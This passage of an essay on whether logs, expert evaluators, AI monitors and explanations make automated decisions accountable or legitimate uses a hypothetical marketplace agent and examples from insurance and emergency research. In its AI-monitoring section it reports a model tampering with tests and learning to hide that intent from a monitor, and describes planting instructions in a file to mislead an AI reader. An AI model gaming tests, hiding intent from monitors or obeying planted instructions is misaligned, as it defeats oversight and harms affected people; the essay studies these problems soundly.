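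Nobody could read these entries one by one, but researchers can analyze them statistically. Trujillo and colleagues compared the entries with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of them from X, formerly Twitter. Publication helps because a platform can't easily give two different accounts of its moderation if both are public.

The database is much less useful for checking whether a particular decision was right. An entry records the type of restriction, the rule the platform applied and whether software made the decision, but it does not include the post or listing itself. A researcher could find that a marketplace removed 10,000 listings as counterfeit in a week, but could not tell from the entries whether any of the items were genuine.

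Company accounts are a useful comparison because they have obvious readers. American companies file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which puts them online for free. For "The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors" (2017), Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald used the Commission's server records to count requests for these reports. After they removed automated requests, the average annual report had about 28 requests immediately after filing.

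This undercounts readers, since investors can also get the reports from the companies' websites or from data services. Even so, the audience is tiny for documents that can affect the value of millions of people's savings, though it may be enough for some purposes. An investor who finds a hidden debt on page 90 can sell her shares before others notice, and her selling helps to move the price, so people who never opened the report benefit too. She also benefits financially from the effort, while someone who finds an error in a stranger's suspension has no comparable reward.

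### Users who approve their own agents' actions

People who use personal agents may be the most reliable readers, because they chose the agent, it acts in their name, and many agents ask permission before doing anything risky. A user who reads each request can prevent a mistake instead of discovering it later in a log.

Anthropic reported in "Claude Code auto mode" (2026) that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Users can also let the agent act without asking. New users did so in about 20% of their sessions, and people who had used the tool about 750 times did so in more than 40%, according to Anthropic's "Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice" (2026).

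Users might have approved 93% of the requests because they had stopped reading them, or because 93% were sensible. To tell which, researchers would have to plant some harmful requests among the ordinary ones and count how many users refused them. The same study of autonomy found that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. The experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

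That is a sensible way to supervise a program that edits code, because the user can usually undo a bad edit. It is much less suitable for irreversible actions, such as giving out an address.

Employees who approve an agent's decisions about other people have less time and less at stake. If two employees had to approve the marketplace's 400 daily freezes, each would have 2.4 minutes per case, but a trace takes six minutes to read. The marketplace could truthfully say that a person approves every freeze, even though the employees would not have time to read every trace.

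### Whether a few expert readers are enough

One reply is that ordinary people don't need to read everything themselves, just as diners rely on a few inspectors to check restaurant kitchens. The similar argument about contract terms failed because too few shoppers read them to affect a company's sales. An expert who reads logs doesn't need to affect sales, because she can publish what she finds or take it to a regulator. One reader may be enough if the fault affects thousands of people.

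Rotterdam used software to score about 30,000 people on welfare and help decide whom to investigate for fraud. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* obtained the model and its training data, and described them in "Inside the Suspicion Machine" (2023). By changing one characteristic at a time, they showed that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score, which no welfare recipient could have found by reading her own file.

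But the journalists had much more than a public register entry. They spent two years asking governments across Europe for such material. Most refused, and Rotterdam released the training data by accident. The city had also stopped using the model in 2021, after its own auditors criticised it, so people had been investigated long before outsiders could test the software. Expert readers can find what others would miss, but only if they get the right records in time.

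Logs, registers and audit reports have few readers. In the Netherlands, local authorities use most of the public sector's AI systems, and elected councillors, auditors, ombudsmen and journalists are supposed to oversee them. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) found that all of these groups had limited capacity and expertise. Councillors doubted that they knew enough about AI, and only a few local audit bodies examined such systems, and only occasionally.

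Some experts read audit reports because they can sell what they learn from them. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes how the authors' auditing firm, Eticas, collected and analysed the audits that employers had published under the New York law. The firm used what it learned to build software that helps employers comply, and it published a critique of the law's weaknesses that is useful to other legislators. Rejected applicants gain less from this work because the firm's customers are the employers.

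### Evaluators inside AI companies

The best-documented expert readers of this kind now work at AI companies. They assess whether powerful models are dangerous rather than whether an agent treated a seller fairly, but their experience shows what an outsider can learn with privileged access.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

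The reviewers had read the internal version of the report. It contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read the whole public report carefully would probably still have formed too favourable an opinion of the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing.

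The two versions of the report also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic told the public "not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, its central estimate was also just below two, but the company added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement, though not false, hid how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, and found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

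Expert readers can also get a document changed. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) issued an updated review and said it expected the company to revise the public version to match.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable to the public, but some of the relevant information would help criminals or competitors, so it shows this information to evaluators and has them publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and cannot veto what they publish.

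OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. The arrangements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower. Two of its four assessors have described their terms in some detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

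| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, similar to employees | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected safety tests |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Confidential details, but it has no veto | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |
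| What the evaluator can reveal about these limits | Whether there were redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affected its conclusions | What access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

Critics of OpenAI's arrangements worry most about outside assessors' access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could see the company's internal messages. She thinks employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Apollo Research's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, and it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information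 or the team can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Access also does not guarantee that the public learns much. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers speed up. That is a fair reason to withhold them, but readers now have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it.

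Whether METR deserves that trust depends partly on its independence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment from Anthropic. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. An evaluator that needs an invitation has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it never does. A tax inspector doesn't have this problem, because the business can't choose a different inspector the next year.

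The marketplace could invite evaluators too. With the full logs and permission to rerun cases, they could discover within days that postcodes affect suspensions. The marketplace might then redact the finding, arguing that it would help fraudsters. Under terms like Apollo Research's, the evaluators could at least report that they had reached a conclusion about fairness and that the marketplace had removed the evidence. A regulator with the power to demand the records would then know what to investigate.

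### When another AI reads the logs

Software can remove the shortage of readers. The marketplace's traces come to 75 million words a day. If using a model cost $1 per million words, reading a day's traces would cost $75, compared with $100,000 for people paid $20 an hour.

People would still have to check the decisions the model flags. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong decisions and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones. In a day's 50,000 decisions, it would flag 45 of the 50 mistakes and 999 correct decisions. Thirteen people could read all 1,044 flagged traces in a day. Only about one in 23 would be a mistake, and the tedium might make the readers careless. But the flagged traces would contain 45 mistakes, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size.

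Experiments suggest that a model can catch misconduct that leaves signs in the text. In "Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior" (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. A second, weaker model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the first model in training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. It learned to hide the intention and went on cheating. If a marketplace trained its agent to satisfy an AI reader, the agent might likewise learn to produce cleaner traces without making better decisions.

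An AI reader is also open to attack. A dishonest buyer could write in a refund demand that the seller has already confessed, or include an instruction to any AI that checks the file. People reading the log would probably find this odd, but a model might accept the claim or follow the instruction. Even an expert company can leave gaps in its monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

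If the reader and the agent share a flaw, the reader may miss it. A model trained on similar data might also treat nine refund demands in an hour as obvious fraud. Using a model from another company would help, but any reader would have to compare cases to discover the postcode's role.

AI could add most by comparing cases across logs. A person who reads 500 traces a week cannot remember which involved similar sellers in different towns. A model with a year of logs could match thousands of such pairs, detect that sellers in one postcode are suspended more often for the same behaviour, and flag some of those cases to be rerun to confirm the pattern. That work used to require a team like the one that investigated Rotterdam.

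When an AI reads the records, who controls it matters more than how well it reads. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude, the company's own model, reviews the misalignment assessment. Such a review can catch gaps in an argument, but it offers little independent assurance because the assessment is partly about whether people can trust Claude. The marketplace's own AI reader would have a similar weakness, since the marketplace could decide which patterns the reader looks for and who hears about them.

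The camera seller could give her log to a personal agent, which would explain the technical entries and might spot errors such as a duplicated refund demand. For most people, that would be much better than reading the log alone. But her agent has only her records, so it cannot compare her treatment with that of other sellers.

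## Whether transparency makes people accept decisions

Few people read the marketplace's records, but openness might still change how they see its decisions. A suspended seller who gets a letter clearly explaining why may feel the marketplace has treated her properly, even if she never opens the log. Some writers would say that an agent whose decisions most people accept in this way has gained legitimacy.

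### Legitimacy as public recognition

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) equates legitimacy with public recognition, so he is writing about perceived legitimacy. He argues that good performance does not secure it. For example, social media gave huge numbers of people a cheap way to speak and organise, yet the public still asked why a few companies should set the rules for online speech.

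Abiri argues that opacity prevents recognition because people who can't see the reasons for a decision can't tell whether they are acceptable, so even an accurate decision looks arbitrary. He doesn't require a full explanation for every decision. Where that is impractical, an organisation can publish stable principles about what its system will and won't do, send a short letter giving reasons when the consequences are serious, and offer a predictable review process. The marketplace could announce that its agent freezes only disputed sums, write to the camera seller about the nine refund demands, and have someone outside the fraud team review her case within three days. She would probably find this more useful than a complete log.

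Abiri sees a limit to what a company can achieve this way. Meta's Oversight Board reviews some of the company's decisions about posts and publishes its reasons. Such bodies can make moderation less arbitrary, but he thinks they justify only how a company moderates speech, not its power to do so. Good corporate procedure "cannot, by itself, supply authorization". For that, he wants institutions the public already recognises, such as legislatures and regulators, to adopt the rules. Although Abiri starts from what people believe, he agrees with Stone and Mittelstadt that a company can't give itself the right to decide.

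Abiri also accepts that the appearance of order alone can raise perceived legitimacy. In a Chinese study he cites, the bare forms of law had this effect even for online censorship, and without any guarantee of rights or independent courts. He warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which companies publish rules and hold consultations that change nothing.

### Why people accept decisions that go against them

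Abiri relies heavily on the psychologist Tom Tyler. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the law and their dealings with the police and courts, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who thought officials had followed a fair procedure were more likely to see those officials as legitimate, even when the outcome went against them. Those who saw the authorities as legitimate were more likely to report obeying the law.

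Four features of a procedure account for most of its effect on whether people accept a decision: a chance to tell their side, a neutral decision-maker who applies the rules consistently, respectful treatment, and signs that the authority has good motives. In Tyler's later work on American courts, a court's perceived legitimacy depended more on the impression that judges were trustworthy and concerned about people than on neutrality or the chance to speak.

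A published log mainly helps a suspended seller judge whether the decision was neutral. It gives her no chance to speak and shows no particular concern for her. A letter could do better, and an AI agent can write a patient, courteous one to every suspended seller at almost no cost. But the courtesy is poor evidence of the marketplace's motives, because the same software would produce an equally courteous letter for an unjustified suspension.

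Letting people comment can make a procedure seem fairer to them even when their comments can't affect the decision. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, let others comment only afterwards, and gave a third group no chance to comment. Students who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never commented did. People evidently value being heard for its own sake. A marketplace could exploit this by inviting comments that nobody reads.

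Much of the evidence for Tyler's theory is correlational, and people who already like the police may judge their procedures more favorably. In "Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance" (2017), Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep found little evidence that changing how officials treat people makes those people more law-abiding. Results matter too. Research on American courts, cited in Waldman and Martin's *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), found that people who disagree with a ruling tend to think the court less legitimate.

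### Access to the algorithm or an explanation of it

Officials who want people to accept a decision could publish everything about it or explain it. Karl de Fine Licht and Jenny de Fine Licht argued for explanation in 2020, though Waldman and Martin treat their argument as a theory that needs testing. They would have officials tell the public the grounds for a decision and who answers for it, and leave the code and full records to auditors and researchers. Full disclosure can bury the facts people need, and it can disappoint them because real decision-making is messier than they expect. Officials who are being watched may also avoid asking basic questions about a system they don't understand.

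In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested separately how access to an algorithm and an explanation of its decision affect trust. Participants read about an algorithm that led to a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, or to a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. An explanation raised trust more than access did, and some of the added trust extended to the human official, but the effects were not consistent across the two cases.

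Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025 with mixed results, according to FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Explanation again increased trust, but access also mattered. It seems fairly safe to conclude that explanations help, but it is too early to rule out an effect of access.

Whether people get an explanation may matter more than what it contains. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) used a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to advise the public. The first experiment tested explanations of the procedure, the reasons, or both on 717 people, and the second tested specific instructions on 1,005 more. Every kind of explanation raised trust, and in the first experiment explanations also made people more likely to follow the advice.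 The researchers suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain itself.

### Notices, oversight and results

Waldman and Martin measured the effect of notices directly. They asked 294 Americans to each read 30 short descriptions of decisions by a computer program, on subjects ranging from potholes to parole. Participants rated each decision on a slider from −100 (strongly disagree that the decision is legitimate) to +100. Another 305 people rated similar decisions by humans.

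| What participants read | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A program decides, with no notice or oversight | −26.4 |
| A program decides, and the organisation notifies citizens | −3.9 |
| A program decides, and a professional oversees it | +8.9 |
| People decide | −8.7 |

A notice improved ratings about as much as cutting the program's error rate by twenty percentage points, and it would be far cheaper. Part of the difference in ratings may be a reaction to secrecy, because the descriptions without a notice stated that the organisation told citizens nothing.

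Participants rated oversight even higher, although they were told only that the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the decision. They didn't know how much time this person had or whether she ever overruled the program. They could have given the same rating to an overseer who had no time to read the traces.

*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine surveys about private companies' decisions on advertisements, music, videos, hiring and insurance claims. Notices and impact statements did not generally make these decisions seem more legitimate. Decisions that people could appeal were rated one to eight points higher than decisions with only a notice, depending on the survey. In the survey that varied only the type of decision and the result, a bad result for the person lowered the rating by 44 points.

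Ratings also fell sharply when participants read that a decision had an objectionable basis, by 23 to 35 points if the program had partly relied on the day of the week and by 40 to 47 if it had relied on race. The camera seller's postcode resembles the day of the week as a factor, and would resemble race if it served as a proxy for it. A trace that showed the postcode's influence could therefore reduce acceptance of the marketplace's decision by far more than an appeal would raise it. Leaving the postcode out of the trace would avoid that loss unless somebody found out.

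Most participants in such surveys judge decisions about strangers, and the people affected may see things differently. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research on AI in welfare decisions. People who didn't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers rewarded realistic estimates. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not change recipients' basic rejection of AI. A survey of the marketplace's customers might likewise make suspended sellers seem more content than they are.

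### Showing people a model's reasoning

Newer experiments show people a model's reasoning trace. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants made decisions with an AI's help, and some saw its reasoning. Participants who didn't see the reasoning agreed with the AI in 88.7% of their final decisions, compared with 90.7% for those who saw a long version. In a later phase, participants had a relevant fact, a measure of "personality fit", and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it. The reasoning still raised agreement, from 77.3% to 81.3% with a brief version and 81.7% with a long one.

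The increase was modest, about four decisions in a hundred, but it occurred where people had good reason to rely on their own knowledge. The employee who reviews the seller's appeal may be in this position. If he knows about her ten years of excellent ratings and the agent never looked at them, reading the agent's trace could make him give the ratings less weight.

People also seem to judge reasoning by its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people AI explanations of moral scenarios with planted omissions, contradictions and invented details. Participants often trusted an explanation because they agreed with its conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. A confident tone made them examine it less closely but had little effect on their agreement or stated trust. The seller may therefore be a better critic of her trace than the general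 public, because she disagrees with its conclusion. Buyers who are glad that the marketplace is catching fraudsters have less reason to look for mistakes.

Presenting an AI's reasoning more clearly doesn't necessarily help people judge its answers. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared ordinary reasoning on mathematical word problems with a version designed for readers. The 80 participants found the redesigned text more useful and easier to use, but there was no significant difference in their trust or in how accurately they judged the AI's answers. A sample this small could miss a modest improvement. Still, a designer who measured only whether people found the text useful would have considered the redesign a success.

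### Reasons with nothing in them

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues tested whether a reason has to be informative to get people to agree to a request. A researcher asked people at a university photocopier to let her go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed when she gave no reason, and 94% agreed when she said she was in a rush. When she said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier, 93% agreed.

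The less famous half of the experiment, in which the favour was large, is more relevant to a suspension. When the person asking had many pages to copy, 24% of people agreed whether they heard an empty reason or no reason, compared with 42% when the person said she was in a rush. Langer argued that people respond without thinking to the familiar form of a request and its reason, until the favour is large enough to make them think about it.

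Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in software in "The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems" (2019). Thirty people used an app that recommended meals and gave a real explanation, an empty one or none. People trusted the app about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. However, each group had only about ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

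*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) provides much better evidence. In the study, 4,250 Germans read official letters about a refugee's transfer, a nursery place and a university application. In the nursery case, some letters only refused the place. Others added that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations", or stated the general rule, or explained what would have led to an offer, or gave the actual cause, which was that the nurseries the mother had chosen were full. Participants then rated fairness on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much each addition raised the rating compared with a letter that gave no reasons.

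| What the letter added | Decision by a person | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to "applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| What would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Why this application failed | 0.82 | 1.22 |

For automated decisions, an empty reason had about a quarter of the effect of a specific one. Specific reasons also reduced the advantage of human decisions over automated ones from about 0.5 points to about 0.2. People clearly notice the content of reasons. The exception was the university application, where an empty reason from a human official did as well as a specific one.

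The seller would probably notice that a letter citing only the marketplace's rules gave her no real reason. She has lost her income, so like the people asked for a large favour at the photocopier, she has good reason to pay attention. A letter that gives a specific but wrong reason is a bigger danger. The participants in Germany read about invented cases and couldn't check whether the nurseries were really full. If an authority had made up that reason, they would have read the same words and given the letter the same rating.

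### What acceptance is worth

If people accept false reasons as readily as true ones, their acceptance is not evidence that the reasons are true. Suppose the marketplace sends 1,000 suspension letters, of which 900 give the agent's real reasons and 100 conceal the role of a postcode. If 70% of the sellers who receive each kind of letter accept the reasons given, 700 sellers accept, including 70 who received a misleading letter. Misleading letters make up 10% of the accepted letters, the same share as of all letters sent.

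Acceptance based on a false explanation can't substitute for consent. Valid consent requires knowledge and a chance to refuse, and a seller who accepts her suspension because of a false letter has neither.

This is a problem for a theory that equates legitimacy with recognition, because a convincing lie would then create legitimacy for as long as people believed it. Abiri tries to avoid this by insisting on real reviews and remedies, and he expects people to lose faith in procedures that turn out to be for show. That may happen eventually, but the seller can't see the cases that would reveal the pattern. Stone and Mittelstadt have a better answer. When people believe that a power is legitimate, they believe that it meets some standard, and they can be wrong about that, so the standard can't come from the belief itself.

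Perceived legitimacy still has practical value. Tyler, in *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, argues that threats of punishment are a costly and not very effective way of getting people to comply. In *Procedural Justice, Legitimacy, and the Effective Rule of Law*, Tyler (2003) writes that people are more likely to keep to a decision over time if they "buy into" it. A seller who thinks the process is fair may send her delivery receipts and wait for the review, but if she thinks it is a sham, she may open a new account in her cousin's name. If many sellers do that, the marketplace will have to police everyone more closely.

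Public disapproval can also force an organisation to improve, as in Stone and Mittelstadt's example of the campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple. Abiri thinks governments should treat resistance to AI as a sign that authorisation is missing, the reasons are unclear or people have no way to appeal, instead of dismissing it as ignorance.

But this works only if people's beliefs respond to how an organisation behaves. A soothing false letter might keep the seller from making the complaint that would have exposed the postcode. The marketplace could check for this by measuring whether people accept correct decisions more often than incorrect ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) offers a suitable design, in which the AI was wrong half the time and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. The marketplace could show people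 a similar mix of sound and mistaken suspensions. If its letters made them accept both kinds more often, the letters would be persuading people without helping them judge.

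## Institutions that decide without consent and publish their reasons

Insurers, medical researchers and welfare agencies made binding decisions about people who had not consented long before AI agents existed. Many also published their plans or reasons, or at least wrote to the people affected, so their history is a good guide to what people need besides information.

### An insurer's refusal

In the late 1990s a blood thinner called clopidogrel cost much more than aspirin and was about 8% better at preventing heart attacks in people at high risk. An insurer that refused to pay for it left some members at slightly greater risk so that it could spend the money elsewhere. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked in "Limits to Health Care" (1997) why members should accept such limits from an insurer.

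They doubted that a moral principle could settle the matter, because reasonable people disagree about the principles. In *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*, Daniels describes two patients who need the same donated heart and will die within a week without it. With the heart, Alice would probably live two years and Betty twenty. Giving it to Betty produces the better outcome, but Alice can ask why she should lose her only chance because somebody else would gain more. One philosopher has proposed a lottery that would give Alice a one-in-ten chance. Others would give both women an equal chance, or choose Betty.

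People who can't agree on the right answer may still agree on a fair way of reaching one. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares this to a criminal trial, where people can accept an acquittal as properly reached even if they think it was wrong. Daniels and Sabin set four conditions for a fair process, which they call accountability for reasonableness:

1. *Publicity.* The insurer makes its decisions and the reasons for them public.
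2. *Relevance.* Managers, clinicians and patients can all accept that the reasons are relevant to meeting members' varied needs with limited money.
3. *Appeal and revision.* Members can challenge a decision, and the insurer can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
4. *Enforcement.* Voluntary or public regulation ensures that the insurer meets the other three conditions.

A patient who is refused coverage can accept that cost is relevant even if she thinks the insurer weighed it wrongly and that 8% fewer heart attacks is worth the money. She could not be expected to accept a refusal whose real purpose was to protect the chairman's shares in an aspirin company.

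Publicity also becomes more useful over time. Daniels argues that published decisions build up like case law, so members can check whether an insurer handles similar treatments the same way.

### Why joining a plan is not enough

The insurer could answer that its members consented to its limits when they joined. Hall (1993) makes the best version of this argument in *Informed Consent to Rationing Decision*: if insurers disclose their general rules and financial incentives at enrolment, enrolling could count as consent to later refusals. *Trust and Informed Consent to Rationing* replied that Hall relieved health plans of their obligations too readily, and suggested giving people more concrete information, such as how many days they would wait for an appointment.

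Daniels and Sabin don't rely on enrolment because many members have no real choice of plan. A researcher at the Kaiser Family Foundation told the trade magazine Managed Care that employers in the United States were increasingly choosing plans for their staff. The American Prospect reported that some states locked people on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes, into a single plan, generally the cheapest.

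Better disclosure would not have given these people an alternative. Even someone choosing among ten plans could not have known how each would cover a drug that did not exist yet. Daniels and Sabin therefore think an insurer owes its members reasons and a chance to appeal, regardless of how they joined.

### What the four conditions leave open

In *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, Badano (2017) objects that the relevance condition excludes too little. Cost, severity, age, innovation and disadvantage are all relevant to spending a health budget, but the framework gives no method for weighing them against each other. Committees have to use their intuitions, which are hard to explain. A committee that drug companies had lobbied heavily could publish a list of relevant reasons, and nobody could tell that the lobbying had changed the decision.

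The camera seller faces the same difficulty when a trace lists nine refund demands and omits her postcode. Case law is a partial remedy, because people can compare decisions and ask a committee why it weighed age heavily in one and ignored it in the next. Comparing decisions works better for the marketplace than for a health service, because the marketplace's agent makes thousands of similar decisions and engineers can rerun them.

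Badano also objects to the weight that the framework lets institutions give to total benefit. Suppose a sum of money could give ten people five more healthy years each, or a thousand people one more month each. The months add up to about 83 years and the longer gains to only 50, so a calculation of total benefit favours the months. But each of the thousand people gains only a month, while ten people each miss out on five years. Similarly, a fraud rule might save 100,000 buyers a dollar each and cost 20 honest sellers $4,000 each. It would produce a net gain of $20,000, but the sellers would still have a strong complaint.

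Insiders may also misjudge which reasons the public would find relevant. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* examined a programme to shorten waiting times in Ontario. The public took no part in the programme's decisions, so no one could know whether the experts had chosen and applied reasons as the public would have.

The conditions may also demand more than legitimacy requires. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, the main American health insurance reform, after much bargaining that had little to do with reasons everyone could accept. The law still seems legitimate, presumably because elected representatives passed it. If so, a decision can get its authority from who made it, even when the public reasoning was poor.

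The framework's main gap as a model for AI agents is that its four conditions mostly concern how limits are set. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, observes that the moral legitimacy of limits also depends on who has the authority to set them. An institution that met all four conditions would therefore still need some right to decide, as the self-appointed litter constables would. A public health service gets that right from legislation, and a private insurer gets part of it from contracts and regulation.

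Daniels insists that "there must be no secrets where justice is involved", and an English case shows how much this can require. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the National Health Service on which drugs to fund, restricted a drug for Alzheimer's disease. It gave the drug's supplier, Eisai, a read-only copy of the economic model behind the decision. In 2008 the Court of Appeal held that this was unfair, because Eisai needed a working version to change the assumptions and test the result. By that standard, the marketplace would have to let somebody rerun the seller's case as well as read about it.

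### Research on patients who cannot be asked

A patient who is bleeding to death after a car crash can't consent to a trial of a new treatment, and her family may be hours away. If researchers always needed consent, doctors would go on using emergency treatments that nobody had properly tested. Since 1996 a federal rule, 21 CFR 50.24, has let American researchers enrol such patients without consent.

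The rule applies only if an ethics board, with the agreement of a doctor not involved in the study, finds that the trial meets several conditions. The patients' lives must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and a trial must be the only way to get the evidence. The patients must be unable to consent, there must be no time to reach someone who could consent for them, and it must have been impossible to identify them in advance. The treatment must offer the patients themselves a prospect of benefit at a reasonable risk, and it must be impractical to run the trial without the exception.

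Researchers also have duties to the people from whom the patients will come:

- Before the trial, they must consult representatives of the community and publicly disclose their plans, the risks and the expected benefits.
- During it, an independent committee monitors the data. Researchers must try to reach a relative in time to ask for consent or hear an objection.
- As soon as they can, they must tell the patient or her family about the trial and that she may leave it without penalty.
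- Afterwards, they must publish the results and describe who took part.

Consulting a community is different from obtaining its consent. The ethics board makes the decision, and residents who oppose the trial at a public meeting cannot veto it. Residents also cannot consent for a neighbour who did not attend. Disclosure is one of many safeguards in the rule, and researchers could not drop the others by advertising more.

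Katie McClure and colleagues surveyed 530 patients and visitors in emergency departments (*Academic Emergency Medicine*, 2003). Although 88% thought researchers should inform people before enrolling them, 70% would not have objected to being enrolled in an emergency study without consent. Very few knew of such studies in their community, and most would not have attended a public meeting about one. Researchers have since advertised trials on Facebook, which can reach many more people, but people who are shown an advertisement may not read it.

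Low awareness undermines the right to opt out in advance, which some trials offer through a bracelet that ambulance crews can recognise. Suppose a city has 500,000 residents, of whom 10% would refuse a trial if asked and 5% have heard of it. If those who would refuse are no better informed than anyone else, only 2,500 of the 50,000 have heard of the trial. Researchers could enrol the other 47,500 against their wishes without breaking any rule.

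The duty to describe who took part is useful even to people who never hear of a trial. William Feldman and colleagues reviewed trials under the exception in a 2018 *Health Affairs* paper and found that Black people made up about 29% of participants but about 16% of the populations where the trials took place. A patient's family could not have discovered that from her records. The difference doesn't establish that the trials were unfair, since rates of serious injury differ between groups, but the public can use it to decide what to ask about.

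### The PolyHeme trial

Northfield Laboratories made PolyHeme, a blood substitute, from human haemoglobin. It did not need to match a patient's blood type, so ambulances could carry it. In a trial that ended in 2006, Northfield tested it on about 700 badly injured patients at 29 American trauma centres. In the ambulance, patients received either PolyHeme or salt water, which restores fluid but carries no oxygen. Few people objected to this part of the trial because ambulances did not normally carry blood.

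The dispute was over the hospital stage of the trial, when patients in the PolyHeme group could keep receiving it for up to twelve hours even though real blood was available. In a 2006 open letter to ethics boards, Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson argued that this stage broke the federal rule, because blood was a satisfactory treatment and researchers could not withhold it without consent. Supporters replied that stored blood has its own risks, and that PolyHeme might reduce organ failure if patients received it for longer.

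The critics had the better argument about consent. A possible advantage over blood was a good reason to run a trial, but it did not make blood unsatisfactory. Hospitals held meetings, issued press releases and offered bracelets, but these steps had no bearing on whether the rule's medical conditions were met.

The disclosures were incomplete too. In February 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on an earlier trial in surgical patients, whose results Northfield had not published. Ten of the 81 patients who received PolyHeme had heart attacks within a week, compared with none of the 71 who received blood. Northfield thought the heart attacks happened because doctors had given some patients too much fluid. That may have been right, but people at the community meetings needed to know about the heart attacks to judge the explanation.

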